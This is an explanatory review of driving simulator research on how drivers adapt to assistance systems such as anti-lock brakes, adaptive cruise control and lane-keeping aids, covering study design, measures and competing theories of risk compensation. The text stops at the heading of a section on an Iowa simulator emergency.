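# Driving simulator studies of how drivers adapt to assistance systems

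## Driver assistance systems, driving simulators and what is measured

Driver assistance systems brake, keep a distance or steer for the driver, some only for an instant in an emergency and others for hours at a time. Engineers build them to make driving safer or less tiring, but drivers may change their behavior once they have such help. For example, a system that keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead supplies a safety margin that used to depend on the driver's attention. The driver can keep that margin or use it up by going faster or looking at a phone. Researchers call using it up behavioral adaptation, meaning a change in how people drive that follows a change to the vehicle or road and that the designers did not intend. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, list higher speed, closer following, distracting activities and longer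 trips among its usual forms.

Experiments are needed to determine whether such changes cancel a system's benefit, and many are done in driving simulators. To understand them, readers need to know what each system does, how a simulator session runs, and what the resulting measurements mean.

### What the systems do and what they leave to the driver

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking, or ceasing to turn, under hard braking. A locked wheel skids, and a car whose front wheels skid cannot be steered. Sensors measure the speed of the wheels, and when one is about to lock, a control unit lowers the brake pressure and then restores it, as many as 15 times a second, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration explains in *Antilock Braking Systems* (1996). The driver still decides when to brake and has to steer. The agency adds that most of these systems also shorten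 the stopping distance, particularly on wet or slippery roads, but the Georgia Department of Driver Services, in *Antilock Braking Systems (ABS)*, tells drivers not to count on this. When no wheel is about to lock, the brakes work like ordinary brakes, so a driver may go for months without feeling the system. When it acts, the pedal pulses and the tires do not screech.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a set time gap to the vehicle ahead. The driver chooses the speed and the gap, steers, watches the road, and brakes when the system cannot. Only some versions can bring the car to a stop and set off again, according to the National Academies' *Evaluating and Delivering Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Education* (2025). Drivers easily notice ACC working in normal driving because they don't have to use the pedals. However, Sullivan, Flannagan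 and colleagues (2016) point out in *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that drivers have trouble noticing and understanding a limit they seldom reach.

The term lane-keeping assistance covers two different products. One reacts only when the car approaches or crosses a lane line, so a careful driver may rarely activate it. The other steers continuously toward the middle of the lane, and the driver feels it in their hands. The National Academies list this second type separately as lane centering assistance.

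Haptic steering guidance is a way of giving such help through torque on the steering wheel, which the driver can follow or override. In the continuous version that Melman and colleagues tested, a computer predicts where the car will be 0.7 seconds later and sets the torque by a simple rule:

torque = (P × predicted distance from the lane center + D × predicted error in heading) × K

P, D and K are constants, so the wheel pushes harder the further the car is about to stray. The system steers the car if the driver holds the wheel loosely, but the driver can override it by gripping firmly.

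Partial automation combines continuous steering with speed control. The UK Department for Transport, in *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), names Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples on the market. The car can go for long stretches without correction, but the driver must watch the road all the time and be ready to act at once. With conditional automation, the system drives within certain conditions, and the driver need not watch the road but must take over when the system signals. In both cases the driver knows that the system is on but may not notice when it can no longer handle the situation.

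Most researchers place these systems on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What remains for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns or helps for a moment, if anything | All of the driving |
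| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | The other half of the task, and supervision of the system |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Constant supervision |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives within certain conditions | Taking over on request |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives within a specific environment, without needing the driver as a fallback | Nothing within that environment |
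| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives everywhere | Nothing |

ACC is a Level 1 system. Automatic emergency braking, ABS, stability control and lane-keeping assistance that only reacts near a line are not included in the automation levels, because they intervene briefly and do not carry out any part of the driving continuously. The levels describe the role the designer expects of the driver, whatever the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with ACC on is still the driver. According to a chart in SAE Update (2022), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

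The levels are used more loosely than the standard defines them. The Department for Transport complains about labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) treats a lane-keeping system as Level 1, though the system vibrated the seat near the lane edge and steered only after the car had crossed the line. What a system did in the experiment is a safer guide than its level.

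Many researchers expect drivers to adapt more to a system when its help is more noticeable. If they are right, ABS should change everyday driving less than ACC or continuous steering assistance does. This prediction needs to be checked against the evidence, and one complication is that drivers can know from the sales brochure that their car has ABS without ever having felt it work.

### Simulators and why researchers use them

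In a driving simulator, a person uses a steering wheel and pedals to drive a virtual car. A computer calculates how the car would respond, and screens show the resulting view of the road. Researchers can repeat the same traffic for every participant and stage dangers that would be irresponsible to arrange on a real road. In *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) give the ability to stage such dangers as the reason simulators are widely used in research on automated systems.

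In a fixed-base simulator, the seat stays in place. Melman and colleagues used one at Delft University of Technology, with three projectors that filled 180 degrees of the driver's view, a motor that produced realistic forces on the steering wheel, and a shaker in the seat that imitated road rumble. A moving-base simulator tilts and shifts the driver to imitate acceleration. The Federal Highway Administration mounts a compact sedan in front of a curved 200-degree screen, on a platform that can move along three axes and rotate about each of them. Some cheaper set-ups use only a single monitor on a desk.

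Simulators can make people sick, probably because the eyes sense motion that the inner ear does not sense, or senses differently. *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity* (de Winkel, Talsma and Happee, 2022) pooled 41 experiments and found less sickness with better visuals, though that advantage may vanish when the base does not move. The *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* found that simulators reproduced road behavior, at least in direction, in about half of the studies and failed to do so in a third, with no straightforward link to how realistic the equipment was.

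### A session from start to finish

The Delft experiment followed the usual order. Its 24 participants signed a consent form and answered questions about their driving experience and how often they broke traffic rules. The experimenter told them to keep both hands on the wheel, drive as they normally would, and hit as few as possible of the cones lining the road. The experimenter gave them no target speed and declined to answer questions about it.

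Before each measured drive, the participant practiced for about six minutes on a similar road. The experimenter explained how the steering guidance worked and made sure the participant had felt it work, for example by having them steer well off center until the wheel pushed back. Drivers may adapt to a system only after they have formed a mental model of it, an understanding of what it does and where it stops working. Without practice, an experimenter who finds no change in driving can't tell whether drivers chose not to adapt or had not yet grasped what the system offered.

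Each participant next drove 13.9 km four times, once without guidance and once with each of three versions of the guidance. The unassisted drive is the baseline, because a simulator speed of 110 km/h is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the same people drive unassisted. After each drive, participants got out for five minutes and filled in questionnaires. On one, the NASA Task Load Index, they rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Another had nine items on how useful and pleasant the system was. The whole visit took about an hour and a half.

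Most sessions also contain a critical event, a staged hazard to which the driver must respond to avoid a crash. At Delft, a sharp bend near the end of the road served a similar purpose, because a car going faster than about 125 km/h could not hold it. Such events surprise a person only once, and the bend is unlikely to have surprised anyone by the last of the four drives, since all of them used the same road. The Federal Highway Administration instead spread its events out, so that its 48 participants, who attended four sessions over two weeks, met unexpected hazards only in the first and last (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2022).

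Researchers also choose conditions that make adaptation more likely to appear. The lane at Delft was 2.2 m wide and the car 1.8 m, which left 20 cm on either side, and a red dot on the screen marked each cone hit. Melman and colleagues wanted drivers to feel the benefit of the guidance quickly, so that any change in speed would show sooner. Such conditions are useful for detecting an effect but not for estimating its size on an ordinary road.

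### Within-subject and between-subject designs

At Delft, every participant drove in every condition. This within-subject design compares each driver with themselves, which makes the results considerably more precise because habitually fast drivers do not distort them. Mean speeds without guidance varied between participants with a standard deviation of 12.7 km/h. The mean speeds of two separate groups of twelve such drivers would typically differ by about 5 km/h by chance, which is as large as many of the effects researchers hope to detect. Melman and colleagues suspect that this is why an earlier comparison of two groups, with and without guidance, missed a difference in speed.

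When each participant completes several drives, one drive can affect the next. Participants get used to the simulator, grow tired, or carry a habit over from an assisted drive into an unassisted one. Experimenters therefore counterbalance, varying the order of conditions between participants so that no condition always comes first or last. This evens out the effects of practice and fatigue, but it does not remove the effect of a habit that carries over only from the assisted drive to the unassisted one.

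In a between-subject design, each participant experiences only one condition. The Federal Highway Administration divided its drivers among four groups: no assistance, lane-keeping assistance, a cooperative form of ACC (in which cars also exchange data by radio), and both systems together. A participant who spends two weeks learning a system can't also serve in the group that never had it, so studies of long-term use often need separate groups and therefore more participants.

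### Speed and distance

Mean speed is the average over a stretch of road, usually without the start and finish. Many researchers also report the share of time spent above a threshold speed. The simulator calculates speed exactly, but people do not choose their speed quite as they do on the road. Green notes in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate* that speed cues differ in a simulator and that participants who ignore the speedometer tend to drive much faster than normal, while some older drivers go very slowly, with no one behind them to honk. Differences between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the speeds themselves.

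Time headway is the time, in seconds, that the car needs to reach the point where the vehicle ahead is now. It equals the distance to that vehicle divided by one's own speed. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 m each second, so a headway of 1.5 s is about 42 m and one of 1.0 s about 28 m. The 14 m between them matter if the vehicle ahead brakes. Suppose that both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard. The room left once both have stopped is then

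speed × (headway − response time)

A driver who needs 1.2 s to brake stops with about 8 m to spare at the longer headway and hits the car ahead at the shorter one.

Headway is defined in two ways. Highway engineers and a glossary from the National Academies measure from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, which includes the length of the leading vehicle, while the other definition covers only the gap between them. Green calculates that at 96 km/h, a gap of 1.0 s behind a 4.7 m car is a front-to-front headway of 1.17 s. Two studies may therefore appear to disagree by that amount only because they define headway differently.

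While adaptive cruise control (ACC) is on, headway mostly reflects the system's setting. The system at the Federal Highway Administration held 40 mph (64 km/h) and a headway of 0.5 s, or 9 m, unless the driver intervened. That headway is little evidence of what the participants would have chosen.

Time to collision is the time until impact if both vehicles keep their present speed and path. It equals the gap divided by the difference in speed, so it is infinite for two cars at the same speed, however close they are. If both are travelling at 100 km/h and the one ahead slows to 80 km/h, the following driver closes in at 5.6 m/s, and time to collision is 7.5 s from 42 m but only 5 s from 28 m. Headway therefore describes the margin a driver keeps in calm traffic, while time to collision describes how urgent a conflict has become.

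### Position in the lane

The usual measure of steering is the standard deviation of lane position, or how widely the car wanders around its average position in the lane. Green gives 0.2 m as typical, and the Volpe Center, a transport research center, gives about 0.25 m with substantial variation. A low value usually indicates steady steering, though drivers who deliberately cut curves raise it without having lost control. When an assistance system shares the steering, the value reflects the driver and the system together rather than the driver alone.

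Time to line crossing is how long the car has until it reaches the edge of its lane, the lateral counterpart of time to collision. It shows whether a faster driver has given up safety margin, since better steering can make up for higher speed.

### Attention, responses and crashes

Eye trackers record where drivers look. Researchers count glances, time them, and report what share goes to the road, the dashboard or a phone. A single long glance away can be more dangerous than several short ones, so the average share alone can mislead. Drivers can also look at the road without thinking about it.

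A secondary task is anything the driver does besides driving. If the experimenter requires one, such as a quiz on a tablet, the score shows how much attention the driver has to spare. The time participants spend on an optional task shows how they choose to use that spare attention. Only this choice is adaptation in the full sense, because a better score on a required quiz may just mean that the system has made driving easier.

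Response time measures how quickly a driver responds to an event. Many researchers measure it from the onset of the event to the first observable reaction, such as a movement of the foot. SAE International's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023) calls this interval reaction time, according to Pydre's *SAE Standards*, a guide for users of the Pydre analysis software. Other researchers measure until the response is complete, such as when the brake pedal is down, so two response times are comparable only if both end at the same point. Response times need careful interpretation when drivers have assistance, because a driver with ACC who brakes late may have been inattentive, or may have seen the hazard at once and waited to see whether the car would deal with it.

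Crashes are the most important outcome on the road but the hardest to interpret in a simulator. The experimenter decides how severe the event is and can make it severe enough that everyone crashes. Participants also know that a collision will not hurt them. Researchers can therefore use crash rates to compare groups that faced the same event, but not to estimate anyone's risk in traffic. The Federal Highway Administration also recorded how many drivers in each group touched the brake, to distinguish those who reacted too late from those who never reacted.

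## What counts as behavioral adaptation and what may cause it

In the 1980s, traffic researchers argued over whether drivers cancel out safety measures by taking more risks. John Adams warned the British Parliament that drivers who had to wear seat belts would endanger pedestrians and cyclists. Pfafferott's *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* describes how the controversy led the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to set up a group of experts. The group published its conclusions in the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990).

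*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) still starts from the group's definition, which covers any resulting behavior that the "initiators of the change" did not intend, whether it makes driving safer or more dangerous. According to Pfafferott, the experts wanted a neutral word because the older term "risk compensation" would have committed them to a theory of why drivers change their behavior. Their table of vehicle safety measures lists high-mounted brake lights as possibly changing behavior in both directions.

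Much of the later work uses the term more narrowly, for changes that are both unintended and unwanted. Brain on Board's *Behavioural Adaptation*, a road-safety web page, reserves it for behavior with "negative consequences for safety". Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, accepts the broader meaning but notes that researchers mostly study harmful changes. Focusing on harm leaves out helpful changes, which are also part of a system's net effect. Wege, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioural adaptation in response to driving assistance technologies*, place drivers' responses on a continuum from increased to decreased safety.

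### Three hard cases

Suppose a driver who normally keeps 1.5 s behind the vehicle ahead switches on ACC, and the system holds 1.0 s. The shorter headway is not adaptation under either definition, because the engineers chose it. Many cruise control studies have this problem because they use preset headways. If the driver can choose between several settings and moves to the shortest one after a few weeks, that choice is at least the driver's own behavior, although the manufacturer offered the setting.

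Suppose a driver comes up behind a stationary queue, believes ACC will brake for it, and waits too long to brake. The makers neither intended nor wanted this, so it counts as behavioral adaptation under both definitions. But the driver hasn't decided to give up any safety margin, and would have braked earlier with better information.

The third driver looks at the road more because ACC removes the need to keep checking the speedometer. Under the narrow definition, this can't be adaptation because it is an improvement. Under the OECD's definition, it depends on what the designers intended. If they built the system partly to free the driver's eyes, the extra glances are a planned effect and not adaptation. Outsiders can rarely find out what designers intended. Pfafferott reports a practical remedy from the OECD group, which advised researchers to state clearly, when planning a study, a measure's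 aims and their own hypotheses about adaptation.

The wide definition is better for weighing a system's benefits against its drawbacks. But neither definition separates drivers who knowingly relax from drivers who are mistaken about the system, and these two problems need different remedies.

### Adaptation or an incomplete mental model

A driver using ACC may brake late for a stationary car because they were waiting for the system to act, or because they were reading a message even though they knew the system does not respond to stationary cars. A better explanation of ACC might help only in the first case.

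Some researchers treat a driver's misunderstanding of the system as a cause of adaptation rather than an alternative to it. In their 2016 review for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Sullivan and colleagues argue that harmful adaptation can arise when a driver's mental model is incomplete or inaccurate. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios describe a similar model by Rudin-Brown and Noy, in which behavior depends on the driver's mental model, which depends on personality, trust and feedback from the system.

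The two causes should still affect behavior differently over time. A driver who relaxes because the system supplies a safety margin will stay relaxed as long as the margin is there, and may relax further as the system proves reliable. A driver who has misunderstood the system should improve with experience, but only by correcting the mistakes that experience exposes.

In *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, Sullivan and Flannagan had 32 people drive a car with ACC and steering assistance on a highway for about an hour and a half, once a week for five weeks. The drivers received excerpts from the owner's manual before the first drive and rated statements about the systems on a five-point scale after each one. Agreement that ACC detects vehicles of all sizes averaged 4.5 and did not fall over the five weeks, though the manual warned about small vehicles. Beliefs about the steering assistance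 did become more accurate. Ratings of its suitability for construction zones fell by about 0.15 points per drive, and the drivers became more doubtful about using it around potholes, objects, cyclists and pedestrians. They had probably seen the steering system ignore such things, whereas few would have seen ACC miss a motorcycle.

A late response that persists for weeks may be adaptation or an uncorrected mistake. To tell which, researchers need to observe several drives over days or weeks and include a group that drives the same routes without assistance, because people also change as they get used to the simulator. After each drive, researchers need to ask about specific limits of the system to learn what each driver believed at the time. They also need to vary that knowledge deliberately, by demonstrating a limit to some drivers and leaving others to discover it.

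Drivers must also have some freedom to adapt, such as choosing their own speed or whether to do a secondary task. If drivers who have seen the system's limit and answer questions about it correctly still look away more and brake late, that is adaptation. If they brake on time while the other drivers do not, the cause was misunderstanding. Staged emergencies complicate this design because drivers learn something from each one, so the most informative emergency has to come late or happen only once. The US Federal Highway Administration's four-session experiment was an attempt to separate adaptation from misunderstanding in this kind of way.

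A better mental model of the system can also encourage adaptation. Drivers who have learned exactly where it works may, with some justification, look away from the road more in those places.

### What drivers might be keeping constant

Several theories explain adaptation as drivers adjusting their behavior to keep some quantity steady, but they differ on which quantity.

In the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, drivers continually compare the risk they feel with a target level they accept, and act to close the gap. If a new system makes driving feel safer, they go faster or pay less attention until the felt risk is back at the target. Vrolix explains that Wilde applied this to whole populations. Over the long run, in his view, a country's accident rate depends on the risk its people accept, and safety measures that don't change the target don't lower that rate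 for long. The target depends on benefits and drawbacks, such as time saved or fines. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, stress that Wilde did not think people take risks for their own sake.

Wilde drew on an experiment by Taylor from the early 1960s, which Melman, Abbink and colleagues (2018) summarize in *What determines drivers' speed?*. Taylor had 12 people each drive 100 km on roads near London. He measured their galvanic skin response, the change in the skin's electrical conductance with sweating, as a sign of tension. Across 40 stretches of road, the average response had almost no correlation with average speed (r = −0.04). It was about the same in a busy shopping street with many accidents as on a fast country road with few. Taylor concluded that drivers adjust their speed to keep apparent risk constant, but he admitted that the result would look the same if skin response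 were unrelated to risk. The response was higher in less experienced drivers and rose when someone squeezed between moving vehicles, which suggests that it does reflect risk, although the link with experience is weak evidence with only 12 participants.

Fuller proposed that drivers try to keep the difficulty of the task constant. *From Concept to Representation* explains difficulty in this theory as the gap between what the road demands and what the driver is capable of at that moment. In one of Fuller's experiments, 40 people watched videos of roads at different speeds and rated how hard it would be to drive at each speed. Their ratings rose steadily with speed. This shows that people can judge difficulty, but it can't show that they use it to choose their speed, because nobody was driving.

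Gibson and Crooks proposed the oldest of the theories in 1938. They described a "field of safe travel", the area ahead that a car can enter without hitting anything, and thought drivers keep this field in a fixed proportion to their stopping distance. Better brakes would therefore not make driving safer by themselves, because the driver "soon learns this new zone" and keeps the same relative margin. Van Winsum and Godthelp later looked for a constant margin in curves. In their 1996 simulator study, drivers took the gentlest curves about 60% faster than the sharpest, but their minimum time to line crossing was only 14% longer.

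*A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* describes Näätänen and Summala's zero-risk theory, in which driving is a mostly automatic routine and people keep safety margins that feel comfortable, normally sensing no risk. A near miss would make the driver more careful until the feeling of risk had gone.

All of these theories predict that a driver will speed up when steering assistance makes it easier to stay in the lane, so observing this does little to distinguish between them. Airbags provide a better test because they may make a driver feel safer without making driving easier or leaving more room on the road. Drivers should respond to an airbag if they keep risk constant, but not if they keep difficulty or safety margins constant. Vrolix cites several studies that found more adaptation to measures that prevent crashes than to measures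 that only reduce injuries, which favors the theories of Fuller and of Gibson and Crooks over Wilde's. Seat belts are a disputed case. One British analysis found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers after the belt law, but 8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13% more among cyclists, and it could not rule out other causes.

### The objection to constant risk

If risk returned to its target each time, drivers would cancel the whole benefit of every safety measure that did not alter the target. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, tests this with a simple formula:

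actual change in safety = (1 + f) × expected change in safety

Engineers calculate the expected change by assuming that nobody drives differently, and f represents the drivers' response. The measure works as planned if f = 0, achieves nothing if f = −1, and has the opposite of its intended effect if f is below −1. If a device should prevent 10% of deaths and f is −0.4, it prevents 6%.

Wilde's theory requires f to be −1 in the long run, but Evans found widely varying values. Swedish drivers with studded tires took a curve faster than other drivers but still kept a larger margin against skidding. In an experiment on private roads, drivers chose the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an approaching car. Stronger acceleration gave them an extra half second, and they used 0.37 s of it, or about three quarters. Pedestrians using painted crosswalks were about twice as likely to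 be hit as those using unpainted ones, perhaps because the paint made them feel safe without making drivers more careful.

Evans's other argument is that large differences in risk persist. Deaths per mile on some American rural roads were more than nine times as high as on urban interstate highways, and the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times that of 1988. A defender of Wilde can reply that the target is risk per hour, and that drivers cover more miles in an hour on faster roads. This helps only a little, because even if interstate traffic moves twice as fast, a ninefold difference per mile is still more than fourfold per hour.

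A better reply is that people's target level of risk can change. If it depends on costs and benefits, as Hoyes et al. emphasize, people may have come to accept less risk since 1921. But unless someone measures the target independently, this reply can be used to dismiss any evidence. According to Vrolix, the traffic safety researcher Elvik also complained that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target or how to measure it. Evans compares the debate to one over whether the earth is flat, but he concedes that modern drivers on interstates may feel about as safe as drivers on country roads did in 1920. He thinks this claim about feelings should not have the same name as the claim about accidents, which he considers refuted.

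Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their earlier level over about a year, which Wilde attributed to a temporary rise in perceived risk. The abstract of *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Roberston and Pless, cites this kind of switch as evidence for the theory. Sweden's experience is good evidence that drivers respond to what they perceive, but Fuller's theory could explain it equally well, because driving on the unfamiliar side is harder until drivers get used to it. O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, flatly reject Wilde's statement that researchers had validated the theory in road safety.

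There is good evidence that drivers often use up part of a safety gain, but the claim that they always cancel all of it is hard to defend. Economists had reached the same conclusion without assuming that drivers regulate risk like a thermostat. In a model that Vrolix traces to Peltzman in 1975, drivers trade safety against speed. A safety device reduces how much safety they give up by going faster, so a rational driver takes some of the benefit as speed and keeps the rest as safety. The split depends on the driver's preferences, which is one reason to expect differences between people in the same experiment.

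### Learning from outcomes the system has improved

Kovordányi, in *When will Advanced Driver Support Systems be User-Adaptive?*, suggests how adaptation could come about without drivers thinking about risk at all. When a driver turns the wheel or brakes, they expect a certain result. If the result differs, they revise the expectation. Kovordányi borrows an equation from reinforcement learning, the study of how people and machines learn from rewards:

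δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is how good a result the driver expected, and V(next) is how good the situation looks afterward. The reward r lies between −1 and 1, γ sets how much future rewards matter, and δ is the surprise the driver learns from.

An assistance system improves the result without the driver driving any better. For example, a driver who corrects the steering late finds that the car stays in its lane anyway. After this happens enough times, the driver comes to expect good results from late corrections, feels this as extra room for maneuver, and uses it to go faster or pay less attention. Kovordányi thinks this happens below conscious control, so drivers may not notice that their habits have changed.

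On this account, adaptation should build up gradually with the number of improved outcomes, whereas a driver who reasons about risk could adapt as soon as they hear about the system. Adaptation should also last for a while after drivers switch the system off, since they would have to unlearn their new expectations. Drivers should be least prepared for a failure after a long run of success. Kovordányi proposed making the support less predictable, for example by having ACC occasionally follow more closely while leaving its critical threshold unchanged, and planned a simulator experiment with 30 drivers to test such a policy. Kovordányi did not fit the equation to any driver's behavior, so it remains an analogy in this work.

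### Do drivers adapt more to systems they notice?

Learning of this kind requires the driver to perceive an effect, which fits the common expectation that noticeable systems cause more adaptation. Evans wrote in 1991 that no safety change invisible to road users had ever produced a measurable response. Steel beams inside car doors are one such change, since most of the people they protect don't know they are there. Elvik lists six factors that make adaptation more likely, the first being that the measure is easily noticed. In Hedlund's index, which Vrolix describes, drivers must notice the measure, but they must also be affected by it and have both a motive and the freedom to change their behavior.

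Noticing a change in the car is not enough to make drivers adapt to it. Drivers put on seat belts by hand, yet Evans concluded that belt laws hardly changed how people drive, because belts affect only what happens in a crash. *Towards Proactive Adaptive Vehicle Settings* (Melman, 2022) reports that drivers clearly noticed sport modes that changed the engine sound and pedal response. They accelerated harder but did not drive faster on average, either in a simulator or in a real car. However, a sport mode doesn't supply a safety margin, so these drivers had less margin to use up than they would with an assistance system.

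Noticeable help may also mislead drivers about what a system can do. One of the two cars in Sullivan and Flannagan's study steered continuously toward the middle of the lane, while the other intervened only near the edge. Drivers rated the continuous system as more suitable for curvy roads, by 1.2 points out of five. They also thought more highly of that car's ACC, although the two cars had similar ACC. Sullivan and Flannagan suspect that feeling the wheel move constantly raised drivers' confidence in everything the car did. But the cars were different models, one costing about $21,000 and the other $30,000, so other differences between them may have influenced the ratings.

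Researchers still disagree about whether drivers adapt to systems they know about but seldom feel. The OECD's experts thought drivers could adapt to a measure if they had only heard about its effect. Evans thought that reading about an otherwise invisible change would have a tiny influence at most. Anti-lock brakes are the obvious system for testing these views.

### Three theories in one simulator

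Taylor had shown that his measure stayed constant when drivers chose their speed, and Fuller had shown that his rose when someone else set the speed. Melman and colleagues argued in 2018 that a theory of speed choice needs both results from the same measure. If drivers use speed to keep something steady, it should hardly vary when they can choose their speed (constancy), but it should change with the demands of the road when they cannot (sensitivity). The sensitivity test is necessary because a measure that never changes, such as one that only records noise, would also pass the constancy test.

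They therefore had 24 people, mostly students, drive at Delft. The set-up was much like that of the steering guidance experiment, with the same car width, cones along the lane and instruction to hit as few cones as possible. This time the road had four lane widths (2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6 m), each lasting 6 km. An unpredictable sideways force pushed the car slightly, so drivers had to steer even on straight stretches. Each participant completed three runs in varying order, one at a fixed 90 km/h, one at a fixed 130 km/h and one at a speed they chose.

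The researchers used skin response, recorded by electrodes on the hands, as a proxy for Wilde's felt risk. Participants said aloud every 20 seconds how much effort the driving took, from 0 to 10, and these ratings represented Fuller's difficulty. Time to line crossing represented the safety margin. The researchers also measured steering reversals, counting how many times per second the wheel changed direction by more than two degrees.

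Drivers adapted to wider lanes by driving faster. When free to choose their speed, they averaged 92 km/h in the narrowest lane, 124 and 135 km/h in the next two, and 148 km/h in the widest. The table gives the average of each measure in the narrowest and widest lanes.

| Measure | Free speed | Fixed 90 km/h | Fixed 130 km/h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin response (microsiemens) | 7.38 → 7.74 | 7.86 → 7.76 | 7.56 → 7.43 | 0.01 |
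| Reported effort (0–10) | 6.99 → 2.32 | 6.73 → 0.86 | 7.77 → 1.41 | 0.06 |
| Median time to line crossing (s) | 1.24 → 2.96 | 1.15 → 4.88 | 0.65 → 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Steering reversals per second | 0.79 → 0.61 | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.93 → 0.50 | 0.43 |

The score combines the two tests. It relies on Kendall's W, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how far the participants agree in their ranking of the conditions. If every driver's effort ratings put the four lanes in the same order, W is 1, and if the orders have nothing in common, W is 0. The score is then

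(W for lane width at 90 km/h + W for lane width at 130 km/h + W between the two speeds) / 3 − W for lane width at free speed

A perfect measure would score 1, and random numbers would score about 0. For reported effort, the score is (0.92 + 0.96 + 0.69) / 3 − 0.80 = 0.06.

Skin response was not a sensitive measure, since it barely changed with lane width or speed, even at 130 km/h in the narrowest lane, where drivers spent a quarter of the time outside the cones. Melman and colleagues suggest that turning the wheel may have disturbed the electrodes, that a simulator may not make people tense enough, or that skin may respond only briefly to a change in conditions. Taylor's hypothesis may also be wrong. People with a high response in one run also had a high response in the others, so the measurements were not simply unreliable.

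Reported effort and time to line crossing met the criterion of sensitivity but not that of constancy. People drove over 50 km/h faster in the widest lane than in the narrowest and still reported much less effort there. They may have rated the lane they saw rather than the effort they felt, or Fuller may have been wrong. Safety margins were also larger in wider lanes, despite the higher speed. Drivers would have needed to go 350 to 800 km/h in the widest lane to bring time to line crossing down to its value in the narrowest, but the car's top speed was 210 km/h. The constant margin that Van Winsum and Godthelp found in curves evidently does not extend to lanes of different widths.

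Steering reversals did better on the two tests combined. At fixed speeds, people steered much more often in narrow lanes, where small errors matter, and more often at 130 km/h than at 90, because a faster car moves further sideways for the same steering error. These effects largely offset each other when people could choose their speed. They drove 25 km/h faster in the 3.6 m lane than in the 2.4 m lane, but steering reversals only fell from 0.63 to 0.61 per second. Drivers may be choosing a speed that requires a certain amount of steering.

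This idea is promising but has little support. Steering reversals were not part of any of the three hypotheses and came out best among 12 measures, so some of their lead may be luck. They also stayed constant only across the three wider lanes. In the narrowest lane, people steered about a quarter more, but they hit so many cones there that they may have been driving differently. The score also reflects only how consistently drivers rank the conditions, not the size of a change. In his 2022 thesis, Melman concluded that theories based on feelings are insightful but impractical, and that the state of the car and the location predict driving better.

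The experiment changed the road but did not give any driver an assistance system. If drivers regulate how much they steer, they should speed up when a system makes many of the steering corrections for them. Anti-lock brakes should not have this effect, because they don't change ordinary steering.

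## Anti-lock brakes in the simulator, on test tracks and on the road

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) spread through the US car market from 1985. On test tracks they shortened most stops and let drivers steer while braking hard, so engineers expected them to prevent many crashes, but the early crash records were disappointing. In 1994 Kahane compared cars with and without ABS for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On wet roads, cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles and 14% fewer nonfatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists were down 27%. But cars with ABS had 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes and 19% more nonfatal ones. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, say this increase almost completely offset the advantage.

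Other early data showed a similar pattern. Evans compared seven General Motors models from the last year without ABS and the first year with it. The cars with ABS had fewer crashes of most types but 44% more rollovers. Canadian insurers received 9% fewer claims for cars with ABS, but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost hardly changed (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

Results were somewhat better for newer cars. By 2000, an NHTSA analysis by Hertz associated ABS with fewer run-off-road crashes overall, and the only significant increase remaining in fatal crashes was in rollovers of light trucks and vans. In NHTSA's long-term estimate, published in 2009, Kahane and Dang found a net effect on fatal crashes close to zero. Cars with ABS had about 6% fewer crashes of all severities, but still about 9% more fatal run-off-road crashes.

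Behavioral adaptation is one possible reason. Drivers who trust their brakes may go faster or brake later, and a car that enters a bend too fast may leave the road even with ABS. A rival explanation does not involve any change in behavior. A driver who panics may turn the steering wheel violently while braking. This has little effect once the front wheels have locked, but ABS keeps the car steerable, so the same turn may take it past another vehicle and into a tree. Drivers may also misuse ABS by pumping the pedal or by lifting their foot when they feel the pedal vibrate.

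NHTSA began a research program in 1997 to test these ideas. It first looked for faults in the brakes, using nine vehicles in 18 stopping situations. ABS shortened most stops, and the only systematic exception was on loose gravel, where stopping distances grew by 27% on average. Gravel is too rare to explain much, so the agency then studied drivers.

### An emergency on the Iowa Driving Simulator

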